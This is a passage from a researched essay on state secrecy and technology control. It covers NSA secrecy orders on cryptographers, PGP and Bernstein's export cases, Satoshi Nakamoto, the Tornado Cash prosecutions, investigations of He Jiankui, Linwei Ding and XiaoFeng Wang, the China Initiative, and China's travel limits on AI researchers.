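### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

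The NSA already had one legal tool, the secrecy order. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor there. About six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the office gave no justification, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

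Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received a similar order in April 1978. They had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB radios and telephones, in a garage on evenings and weekends. Reason's *Data Privacy*, a magazine article sympathetic to the inventors, reported that they expected to sell it for $200, when comparable devices cost thousands. TIME reported that they had earlier refused research contracts and then consulting work offered by NSA officials.

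The NSA was divided about the Phasorphone, according to a declassified agency study quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The directorates responsible for research and for protecting American communications opposed a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that the invention cleverly used well-known techniques, which it was too late to make secret. The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order anyway, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". The inventors knew nothing of this debate, and when they asked for reasons, the NSA's general counsel replied that these were classified.

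The Patent Office lifted both orders after they became public. It withdrew Davida's in June 1978. Nicolai's group gave its story to the journal Science, which printed it on 8 September, and the office lifted his order on 11 October. The NSA said the danger was less severe than it had first thought. A Pentagon summary in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981) gives no reason for lifting Nicolai's order, but says this happened "during a major media attack on the secrecy system".

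Six months of secrecy still left Nicolai's group little time to file abroad. An inventor had one year from the first application to file in other countries with the same priority date. The group had applied on 20 October 1977, so they had nine days left. They also had little money, and filed only in Canada. According to Reason, they had spent $33,000 on the device and another $30,000 on lawyers. They claimed $2.5 million from the government, but the Army refused, saying nobody had ever withheld their patent.

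Few inventors did better. The House Committee on Government Operations printed a tally of the 29 compensation claims that the Defense Department had received since 1945. The department had settled three, Congress had paid a fourth through a private bill, and five were pending. The other 20 had been denied or withdrawn, though four of those ended in settlements after the inventors sued.

Secrecy orders on people like Davida and Nicolai were also uncommon. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies. It issued 243 secrecy orders, but 200 of those covered applications already marked as classified, so only 43 previously unclassified inventions became secret that year.

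### Voluntary review

After the bill died and the secrecy orders became an embarrassment, Inman turned to persuasion. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called a "dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors, until the vice chancellor asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. The two sides then began to discuss compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. The American Council on Education then set up a study group, which recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA when submitting them to journals.

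Hellman, who had fought the NSA over earlier encryption standards, accepted the plan. Davida cast the group's only vote against it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and he feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. That had not happened by 1982, when Wallerstein counted about 46 papers reviewed. The NSA had objected to two and settled both cases with the authors.

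The plan resembled Breit's committee of 1940, although this time there was no war to make researchers willing to delay publication. It worked partly because the field was tiny. A few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other, published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein doubted that the plan would suit larger fields. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would one day get past the reviewers. The blockbuster that came was a computer program, Phil Zimmermann's PGP, which he never submitted to a journal.

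### Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that protected email with public-key cryptography. In 1991 a US Senate bill included a non-binding clause stating that makers of secure communications equipment should let the government read their customers' messages. The *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a later court case, explains that he wanted strong encryption to spread before it became illegal. He gave the program to friends on 5 June 1991, and it went onto the internet the next day, according to his *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021).

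Americans could legally use PGP within the country, but they needed a licence to export it because US law classed encryption software with weapons. The maximum penalty for exporting it without one was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Zimmermann's lawyer in *Dubois' correspondence*. Nobody knew whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it.

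The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993. That October, Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that he was a target and that his lawyer had advised him not to answer questions about it. In November 1994, customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport near Washington as he returned from a speaking tour. By his account, they questioned him about the case without a lawyer present, though he repeatedly asked for one.

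On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney in northern California announced that his office would not prosecute anyone over the posting of PGP. A copy of the press release in McCullagh's *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release* (1996) is misdated 1995; the message that forwarded it and the defence's announcement both date from January 1996.

The government has never explained why it dropped the Zimmermann case. Dubois (*News Release*, 1996) suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that prosecutors feared a ruling that either posting software within the United States was not an export or the export law was unconstitutional. Prosecutors also had a problem of proof, since Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). The prosecutor in charge told The Irish Times (*Zimmermann case dropped*) that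 the law had not changed, so the next person to post such a program could still face charges.

Convicting Zimmermann would not have taken PGP out of circulation. It had already kept spreading after he agreed to stop distributing it, when the holders of the RSA patents threatened to sue him. Their patent was valid only in the United States, so programmers in Europe and New Zealand wrote version 2.0 with his advice and released it from Amsterdam and New Zealand in September 1992. Americans then downloaded it from abroad. By the time the investigation of Zimmermann began, the best version of PGP was one that other people had finished and published.

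In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, Zimmermann (1993) told Congress that he had written PGP entirely from published research and that the same program could have been written anywhere. He stood to benefit from this argument, but he was right that the knowledge was already public. A March 1994 study, cited in the NSA history, found 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

PGP meant that the NSA could no longer count on breaking encryption by buying a machine big enough to try every key. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 for banks and its own unclassified data, has 56-bit keys, a length the NSA had helped to choose. That allows 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, possible keys. Zimmermann described to Congress a design by Michael Wiener, a Canadian researcher, for a $1 million machine that would try them all in seven hours, using 57,000 chips that each tested some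 50 million keys a second. PGP 2.0 encrypted messages with 128-bit keys, so the same machine would need 2^72 times as long, or about 4 × 10^18 years. An intelligence service could still steal a key or find a flaw in the program.

Export controls did work on companies, which had customers, offices and a share price and so could not ignore the law. Through most of the 1990s, American software companies sold foreigners versions of their products with weak 40-bit keys. But the controls failed against a free program that volunteers willingly copied, and punishing Zimmermann could have done little to stop the copying, beyond frightening other programmers out of releasing similar software.

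### Bernstein and source code as speech

The US government treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that computers could scan. The press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no export licence but never got an answer. Officials allowed the export of another cryptography book, but when an engineer named Philip Karn asked to export its code on a floppy disk, they ruled the disk a defence article.

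Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing of encryption software on constitutional grounds. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He asked whether he could publish them. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that requiring an official's permission before publication is censorship.

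Bernstein won in the trial court, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority objected above all to how much discretion the rules gave officials, who could refuse a licence whenever they thought it inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It called this standard "little better than no constraint at all", in a passage that the Internet Library reprints.

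The ruling established much less in law than the principle campaigners often cite it for, that code is speech. Within days of the decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) cautioned that it might not survive. Less than five months after the ruling, on 30 September, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

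That rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government changed its rules to let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials, and in 2003 the trial court dismissed what remained of Bernstein's suit. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government has more room to regulate it because it also makes machines do things. The export controls survived, and in June 2026 the government applied them to two of Anthropic's AI models.

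### Satoshi Nakamoto

Unlike Zimmermann, the person or group who invented Bitcoin had no known address or lawyer. Bitcoin is a currency that runs on a shared public ledger, the blockchain, which thousands of computers keep synchronised without a bank. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in a paper on 31 October 2008 and started the network on 3 January 2009.

Nakamoto had good reasons to hide. In July 2008 the founders of e-gold, an online currency backed by gold, pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering and licensing offences. On 18 March 2011 a jury in North Carolina convicted Bernard von NotHaus, who had issued a private silver coinage called the Liberty Dollar. Nakamoto also worried about attention, and objected in December 2010 when supporters of WikiLeaks, which had just published secret US diplomatic cables, proposed funding it with bitcoin. Nakamoto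 argued that Bitcoin was too young to survive the consequences. Nakamoto's last post on the main Bitcoin forum followed within days, on 12 December.

The last messages that most researchers accept as genuine are emails from April 2011. On the 23rd Nakamoto told the programmer Mike Hearn that the project was in good hands. On the 26th Nakamoto emailed Gavin Andresen, who had taken over as lead developer, to complain that he kept describing Bitcoin's creator as a mysterious, shadowy figure. The next day Andresen announced that he had agreed to speak about Bitcoin at CIA headquarters, and he has since wondered whether this drove Nakamoto away. The announcement may have ended the correspondence, but Nakamoto had stopped posting four months earlier and had already told Hearn about moving on. A short denial appeared from an old Nakamoto account in March 2014, but its origin is uncertain because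 hackers later got into an email address linked to the account.

Several people have claimed to be Nakamoto, and journalists have proposed others. Newsweek named Dorian Nakamoto, a retired engineer in California, in March 2014, and he denied it. A television documentary in October 2024 named Peter Todd, a Canadian developer, who also denied it. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, has claimed since 2016 to be Nakamoto. The High Court in London ruled on 14 March 2024 that he is not, and the judge later found that he had lied and forged documents on a large scale.

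Nakamoto probably mined about a million of the earliest bitcoins, and whoever holds their private keys can sign a message that anyone can check. Nobody has done so in public. The lack of a signature rules out few candidates, since the real inventor might have lost the keys or prefer to stay hidden, but it is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to be Nakamoto and won't sign.

Requests for government records have not settled the matter. In 2018 the CIA told the journalist Daniel Oberhaus that it could neither confirm nor deny having documents on Nakamoto, and in 2024 the FBI gave another journalist, Dave Troy, much the same answer. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. People read too much into it. An agency also has to give this answer when it has nothing to hide, because otherwise the answer would reveal that it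 did.

In April 2019 Rana Saoud, an official of the Department of Homeland Security, told a conference in Miami that agents had once flown to California and met Nakamoto and three other people behind Bitcoin. James Murphy, a lawyer who follows cryptocurrency, asked the department for its records of the meeting and sued on 7 April 2025 to obtain them. Saoud was describing what colleagues had done, and she did not say how they had verified the identities of the people they met. Murphy has acknowledged that the agents could have met an impostor and told her the story in good faith. Notes of the interview, if they exist, would show that it took place but might not establish who invented Bitcoin.

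The US government mostly regulated Bitcoin without finding Nakamoto. In March 2013 the Treasury declared that businesses exchanging bitcoin for ordinary money had to register and report suspicious customers, as other money transmitters do. These businesses had bank accounts and managers whom prosecutors could charge. Finding the inventor would have given the government little extra power over Bitcoin, because Nakamoto had no special ability to change software that other people ran on their own computers.

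### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, put their names to the program and then made it impossible for themselves to alter. They launched it in 2019 on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and can also run programs, known as smart contracts. Anyone can trace payments on Ethereum from one address to the next, so anyone who learns a person's address can see every payment it has sent or received.

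A user pays a fixed amount, such as 10 units of Ethereum's currency, into the contract along with a scrambled version of a secret number. Many other users deposit the same amount. Later, from a new address, the user proves to the contract that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which. The contract pays out and records a marker that prevents a second withdrawal with the same secret.

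In May 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change its main contracts. They kept running a website that made the contracts easy to use, and they helped design a system of "relayers" who submitted withdrawals for a fee.

Thieves also used Tornado Cash, and on 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it. The Treasury said users had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, but that figure was close to the total that had ever passed through it, lawful or not. Its stronger claim was that the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers, had put through more than $455 million from a single theft. Defenders pointed to legitimate uses. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said he had used the service to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients.

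The Treasury had put the addresses of the contracts themselves on its list, but nobody could freeze the contracts as a bank freezes an account. Pranksters used Tornado Cash to send small sums to celebrities, who could not refuse them and so had technically received money from a sanctioned source. Use of the service fell sharply, but the contracts kept running, and in March 2024 the blockchain analysis company Elliptic reported that Lazarus was using them again.

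Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the president block foreign "property", and the judges held that contracts which nobody can own, alter or keep others from using are not property. They accepted that the service did real harm but said that Congress would have to change the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 but kept Semenov, whom it had sanctioned personally in August 2023.

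The authorities had more success prosecuting people. Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, two days after the sanctions. On 14 May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion in stolen cryptocurrency and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he had only written software, that its purpose was privacy, and that he could not stop criminals from using it. The judges answered that Tornado Cash worked exactly as its developers had designed it, and that they had chosen to build it without any serious barrier to abuse. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

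The Dutch court's reasoning would apply to many developers. If developers remain responsible for everything that happens after they give up control of a program, making it unalterable doesn't protect them. It could even count against them, as a decision to make the harm impossible to stop. But the developers in this case kept a website running and knew about the thefts, and it is not clear that the judges would have convicted someone who had published the code and had no further involvement.

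American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with separate conspiracies to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in an indictment unsealed on 23 August 2023. Police arrested Storm in Washington State that day. The prosecutors described Tornado Cash as a business whose founders paid for the website, profited from a linked token, and knew that hackers were sending stolen money through the service. In April 2022 the founders had added a filter to the website to block sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors called the filter a gesture because anyone could get round it by using another address or going straight to the contract.

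Storm's lawyers replied that he had never held a customer's money and could not have stopped any transfer. They argued that a money transmitter has to control the funds it transmits. The Treasury had given this argument some support in 2019, when it issued guidance that people who merely supply anonymising software are not money transmitters.

On 7 April 2025, before the trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told Justice Department prosecutors to stop pursuing mixing services for what their users did. Prosecutors in New York then dropped part of one charge against Storm, that he had failed to obtain a licence, but kept the part alleging that he moved money he knew to be criminal. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted him on that charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the money laundering or sanctions charges.

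Because the jury deadlocked on the other two charges, prosecutors may try Storm on them again. He asked the judge on 30 September 2025 to overturn his conviction, and by the end of that year she had neither ruled on the request nor sentenced him. Two weeks after the verdict, another senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, had told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. His statement leaves open the question of intent, on which the jurors had split after hearing three weeks of evidence.

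Semenov, a Russian citizen, has not faced a court and was still at large when last reported. If he is in Russia, the Russian constitution forbids the government to extradite him.

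## Scientists who dropped out of sight under investigation: He Jiankui, Linwei Ding and XiaoFeng Wang

Police and prosecutors seldom explain an ongoing investigation, and the people under investigation often keep quiet too. Colleagues and reporters may therefore notice that a scientist is missing weeks or months before anyone tells them why. This happened with He Jiankui in Shenzhen in 2018 and XiaoFeng Wang in Indiana in 2025. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, was by contrast recorded as entering his office in California while he was in China promoting his own AI company.

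### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to create children resistant to HIV. His team recruited couples in which the man had the virus, then edited their embryos with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. They aimed to disable a gene called CCR5, because people without working copies are thought to be immune or highly resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and only a small group of people knew about it.

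He Jiankui hoped to announce the births in Nature, which requires authors to list any human trial in a public registry before they submit a paper. To meet this rule, he posted a description of the trial and genetic data on the twins in China's clinical trial registry on 8 November, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). Antonio Regalado, a reporter at the magazine, found the documents and broke the story on 25 November in *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). The documents showed that the team had tested fetuses as late as 24 weeks, but not whether any child had been born. Soon after the story appeared, He Jiankui announced the twins in a series of YouTube videos.

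On 28 November He Jiankui presented his data at a conference in Hong Kong and then returned to Shenzhen. A week later nobody had seen him in public. The Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily claimed that the president of his university had escorted him back over the border and that he might be under house arrest on campus. Yiu (2018) reported the claim in *Chinese scientist who claimed controversial human gene editing is reportedly missing*, but ABC News could not confirm it. The university denied the claim but did not say where he was.

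Later in December, The New York Times found him in a fourth-floor flat in a university guesthouse. *Chinese Scientist Who Claimed to Make Genetically Edited Babies* describes a dozen men guarding the corridor, who refused to say who they worked for. He could make phone calls and send emails, and a business partner who had spoken to him said he was safe. Apple Daily had been right that he was confined, but it is still unclear which law, if any, allowed the guards to keep him there.

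He Jiankui was out of sight again for most of 2019. On 30 December, a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The state news agency also reported that all three had pleaded guilty and that a third gene-edited baby had been born.

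He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and in November posted photographs of what he called the first day of his new laboratory (Fortune, 2023). In February 2023 he announced that he had a visa for Hong Kong. Officials there revoked it within hours and accused him of making false statements (Associated Press, 2023).

Since then he has been free to talk but not to leave China. *The outcast gene-editor*, a New York Times interview reprinted in the Bangkok Post, reports that his passport has been seized and that an unnamed sponsor provides his bodyguard and the large flat where he met the reporter. Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of the same interview, *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, places the flat in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing. It adds that he said a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had recently offered him a job.

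How much science he does is uncertain. He told The New York Times that he was experimenting on mice in a Beijing laboratory, but according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he has admitted that he has no laboratory there. He told The Free Press that he was about to open one in Austin, Texas, though he could not travel to it. Benjamin Hurlbut, a bioethicist who has known him for years, thinks the authorities now see him as a potential asset. That would explain why they let a convicted man court foreign reporters while they hold his passport, but no official has confirmed Hurlbut's view.

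### Why the state learned so late

He Jiankui took care to hide the project. Prosecutors showed that his team had forged an ethics certificate. His university said it had known nothing, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The registry entry named the university as the source of "funds or materials", according to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). However, He Jiankui wrote that entry himself and had already shown he was willing to deceive.

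Quite a few people knew about He Jiankui's plans. Cohen (2019) traced a "circle of trust" that included a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, heard about the idea before the pregnancies began and said it was nuts, and He Jiankui told him nothing more. Stephen Quake of Stanford reportedly advised He Jiankui on where to publish. Any of these people could have written to a Chinese ministry, but none was responsible for doing so, and most were in another country. They also had little legal basis for a complaint, because the main Chinese ban was a 2003 guidance document for fertility clinics that may not have had the force of law.

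The registry, a Chinese institution, also had the essential facts 17 days before Regalado's story, and its staff apparently treated them as incomplete paperwork. Caixin found that on 8 November the registry told the researchers that their application did not meet its requirements, and that three weeks later they had still not answered its questions about ethics review and consent.

The births probably surprised the central government. An early state media item hailed them as a national success and was then deleted, which is hard to explain if propaganda officials had known about them in advance. The authorities could have found out earlier only if someone who knew about the trial had talked, or if an official had read the trial registry as closely as a reporter would. He Jiankui registered the trial only because he wanted credit for it, so a scientist content to stay unknown would have had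 no reason to register.

### Linwei Ding

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In 2021 he became a permanent resident, so the deemed export rule no longer applied to him.

Ding began copying files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided notice by pasting the contents of confidential documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those, so Google's systems did not detect the original files leaving. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and the second, in 2025, covered more than 1,000, or about three a day.

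The files described how Google builds and runs a supercomputer for AI. They covered its Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips it designs for itself), its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The charges did not concern model weights. A competitor could have learned from the designs how to build the machine, but would still have needed chips and engineers.

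About a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at the office.

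Google discovered Ding's uploads in stages. According to the indictment, its systems detected in early December 2023 that he had uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

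On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company cut off his access, reviewed his network activity and found the year of earlier uploads. Security staff then checked camera footage and saw another employee using his badge. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight. They arrested him in Newark, California, in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft (Fortune, 2024).

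Prosecutors later expanded the case. After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Trade secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner and carries up to 10 years per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, and prosecutors must also show that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

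The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out on 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The timing weakened the prosecution's case, because Ding's best-documented approach to the Chinese state, an application to a government talent programme, came in late 2023, months after he had stopped copying the files at issue.

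*Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a February brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, said Ding stole "on behalf of the Chinese government". After the ruling, no verdict supports that claim, but the theft remains proven, subject to appeal.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

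In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network of five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The department could do this even though the espionage charges had failed in court.

### XiaoFeng Wang

Wang had taught computer security at Indiana University for two decades and led research projects worth nearly $23 million. In mid-February 2025 the university told him that someone had accused him of misconduct, alleging that he had named the wrong lead researcher on a grant and failed to disclose co-authors. In March it put him on paid leave and locked him out of his office and laptop.

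This account comes from Alex Tanford, a retired law professor who heads the local chapter of a professors' association. He saw Wang's correspondence with administrators and described it in Indiana Public Media's *Fired prof accused of research misconduct, FBI involvement unclear* (2025). Tanford called such lapses technical and common, but the university has not published the details, so it is hard to say whether he is right.

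By 18 March Wang's profile had disappeared from the university's website. On 28 March agents from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security searched his homes in Bloomington and Carmel and carried out boxes. That afternoon Provost Rahul Shrivastav fired him by email. Shrivastav wrote that he understood Wang to have accepted a post at a university in Singapore, and that Indiana would not rehire him, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU terminated professor the same day the FBI searched his homes* (2025). The university also fired Wang's wife, Nianli Ma, who worked in its library.

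Neither the FBI nor the university gave a reason, and for several days nobody heard from the couple. Rumours that they were in detention spread among security researchers, many of whom knew Wang's work. NBC DFW found no record of a federal criminal case against either. Their lawyer, Jason Covert, then told Reuters that they had not been detained and that no charges were pending (Vicens, *Cybersecurity professor targeted by FBI has not been detained, lawyer says*). He told Indiana Public Media (2025) that they were safe and looked forward to clearing their names.

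The reason for the searches emerged six months later, after Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford, went to court for the warrant applications. On 3 October a federal court in Indiana ordered their release over the government's objections. A news story reposted on a forum, *Unsealed documents reveal details behind FBI raid of fired Indiana University professor*, reports that agents were looking for evidence of false statements and of theft or bribery involving federally funded programmes. Indiana Public Media's *Newly unsealed warrant shows search of fired IU professor's homes* (2025) describes the matter as suspected research funding fraud. A search warrant, like an indictment, requires only probable cause.

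A year after the searches, the case was still unresolved, and no charges against either of them had been reported. Ma told the Indiana Daily Student in April 2026 that she was home alone and froze when agents arrived with guns drawn. The paper's article, *The FBI searched her homes a year ago* (2026), describes her as still living in "uncertainty".

### What outsiders could infer

It is easier in the United States than in China to tell whether a missing scientist is in custody. American police must bring someone they arrest on a federal charge before a judge without unnecessary delay, which normally creates a court record. The lack of such a record several days after the searches was therefore fairly good evidence that Wang was not in custody, although judges can seal records and immigration detention may not appear in criminal court records. In China, police can hold a suspect for months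 without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement about He Jiankui gave almost no indication of whether he was free.

People seem to have read too much into the deletion of Wang's web page. A university can remove a profile because it has suspended someone, because he is leaving for another job or because the police have asked it to, and at Indiana the first two were apparently both true. The FBI's involvement was better evidence that something serious was under way, but it didn't specifically suggest spying, since the bureau also investigates fraud against federal agencies.

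Google's entry records made Ding appear to be in California while he was away. They were worse than no information, because anyone who relied on them would have been confident he was there, when they proved only that someone had scanned his card. Google discovered the deception by comparing the records with camera footage, but it had no reason to check until it learned about the investor event in Beijing.

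### Secrecy and the China Initiative

Investigators have good reasons to work in secret. A suspect who learns of an inquiry can delete files, agree on a story with associates or flee. Ding booked his one-way flight within a week of Google's first questions. Secrecy can also protect innocent people. In Wang's case, the government argued that unsealing the warrants could impede its investigation and damage the reputations of those involved.

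The argument about reputation was already weak when the government made it. Neighbours and reporters had watched agents carry boxes out of Wang's houses, and strangers were speculating that he was a spy. The warrants listed less serious suspicions, so publishing them probably helped him more than it hurt him. The argument about impeding the investigation is harder to judge from outside, but it is weaker once the suspect knows about the search and agents have his computers. A court could then release the list of suspected offences with witnesses' names blacked out.

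Critics object more broadly that investigations of Chinese-born scientists drive away people the United States needs. Much of the evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. A database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021 listed 77 cases. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the academics faced charges of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American agencies. When the department ended the programme, it said it had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute but accepted that the programme's name had fed a harmful perception.

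Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was among the first professors arrested. Prosecutors accused him of concealing a post at a Chinese university. A jury convicted him and an appeals court later acquitted him, but by then he had lost his tenured job. He sued the university in 2025 and again in July 2026, and in the meantime took an untenured post in Arizona, according to the Kansas Reflector's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026).

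To measure the wider effect, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they would avoid applying. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. But the researchers also tracked the addresses on published papers. According to a Stanford summary of that work, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose 75% after the initiative began, with two-thirds going to China.

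That figure can't be blamed entirely on prosecutors, because the pandemic, hostility towards Asian Americans and better-paid jobs in China also gave scientists reasons to leave in those years. In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2022), Jia, Roberts and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing two groups of life scientists in the United States, those who had worked with colleagues in China and similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating ties to China in 2018, the impact of the first group's work fell relative to the second's. This is better evidence of harm, although it concerns the funding agency's inquiries more than criminal trials. It also measures scientists' output, which is weak evidence of whether they left.

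None of these studies estimates how much theft the initiative prevented, so they can't show whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Deterrence leaves little evidence, and people who defend the initiative on security grounds rarely have figures.

The same dispute continues in smaller cases. In April 2026 Youhuang Xiang, a former researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty to concealing a package of plasmid DNA, small rings of genetic material, that arrived from China labelled as women's clothing. The FBI's Tim O'Malley argued that a false label naturally raises the question of what the sender is hiding. Roger Innes, Xiang's supervisor, replied that the material was harmless and legal to import if declared, according to Indiana Public Media's *‘Hysteria’ or national security?* (2026). Both can be right, because customs officers can't tell from a false label whether a sample is dangerous,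 but that justifies opening the package and perhaps a fine more easily than months in detention and deportation.

The United States can pursue real theft without a programme aimed at one country. Prosecutors charged Ding two years after the China Initiative ended, using evidence from his employer's network. The only part of their case that failed concerned the Chinese government.

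## China's travel controls on AI researchers

Since 2025 Chinese officials have reportedly restricted the travel of AI researchers who are not accused of anything, because of what they know. American investigators, by contrast, pursued Linwei Ding and XiaoFeng Wang because they suspected each man of breaking the law. Nearly all the evidence for the Chinese restrictions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. A published regulation, State Council Order No. 841, also lets ministries stop people from leaving China over technology exports, but its wording doesn't match the reported restrictions.

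### From advice to permission

For years, China has controlled the foreign travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. It rarely restricted travel by employees of private companies, where many of its best AI engineers work.

In early March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to visit the United States and its allies only when necessary. Officials worried that travellers might leak sensitive information or that American companies might buy valuable technology, according to The Decoder's summary, *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. They also feared that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. A precedent was the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms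 company Huawei, by Canadian police in December 2018 at the request of the United States. She could not go home until September 2021. The advice still left the decision to the founders, and some may have welcomed it.

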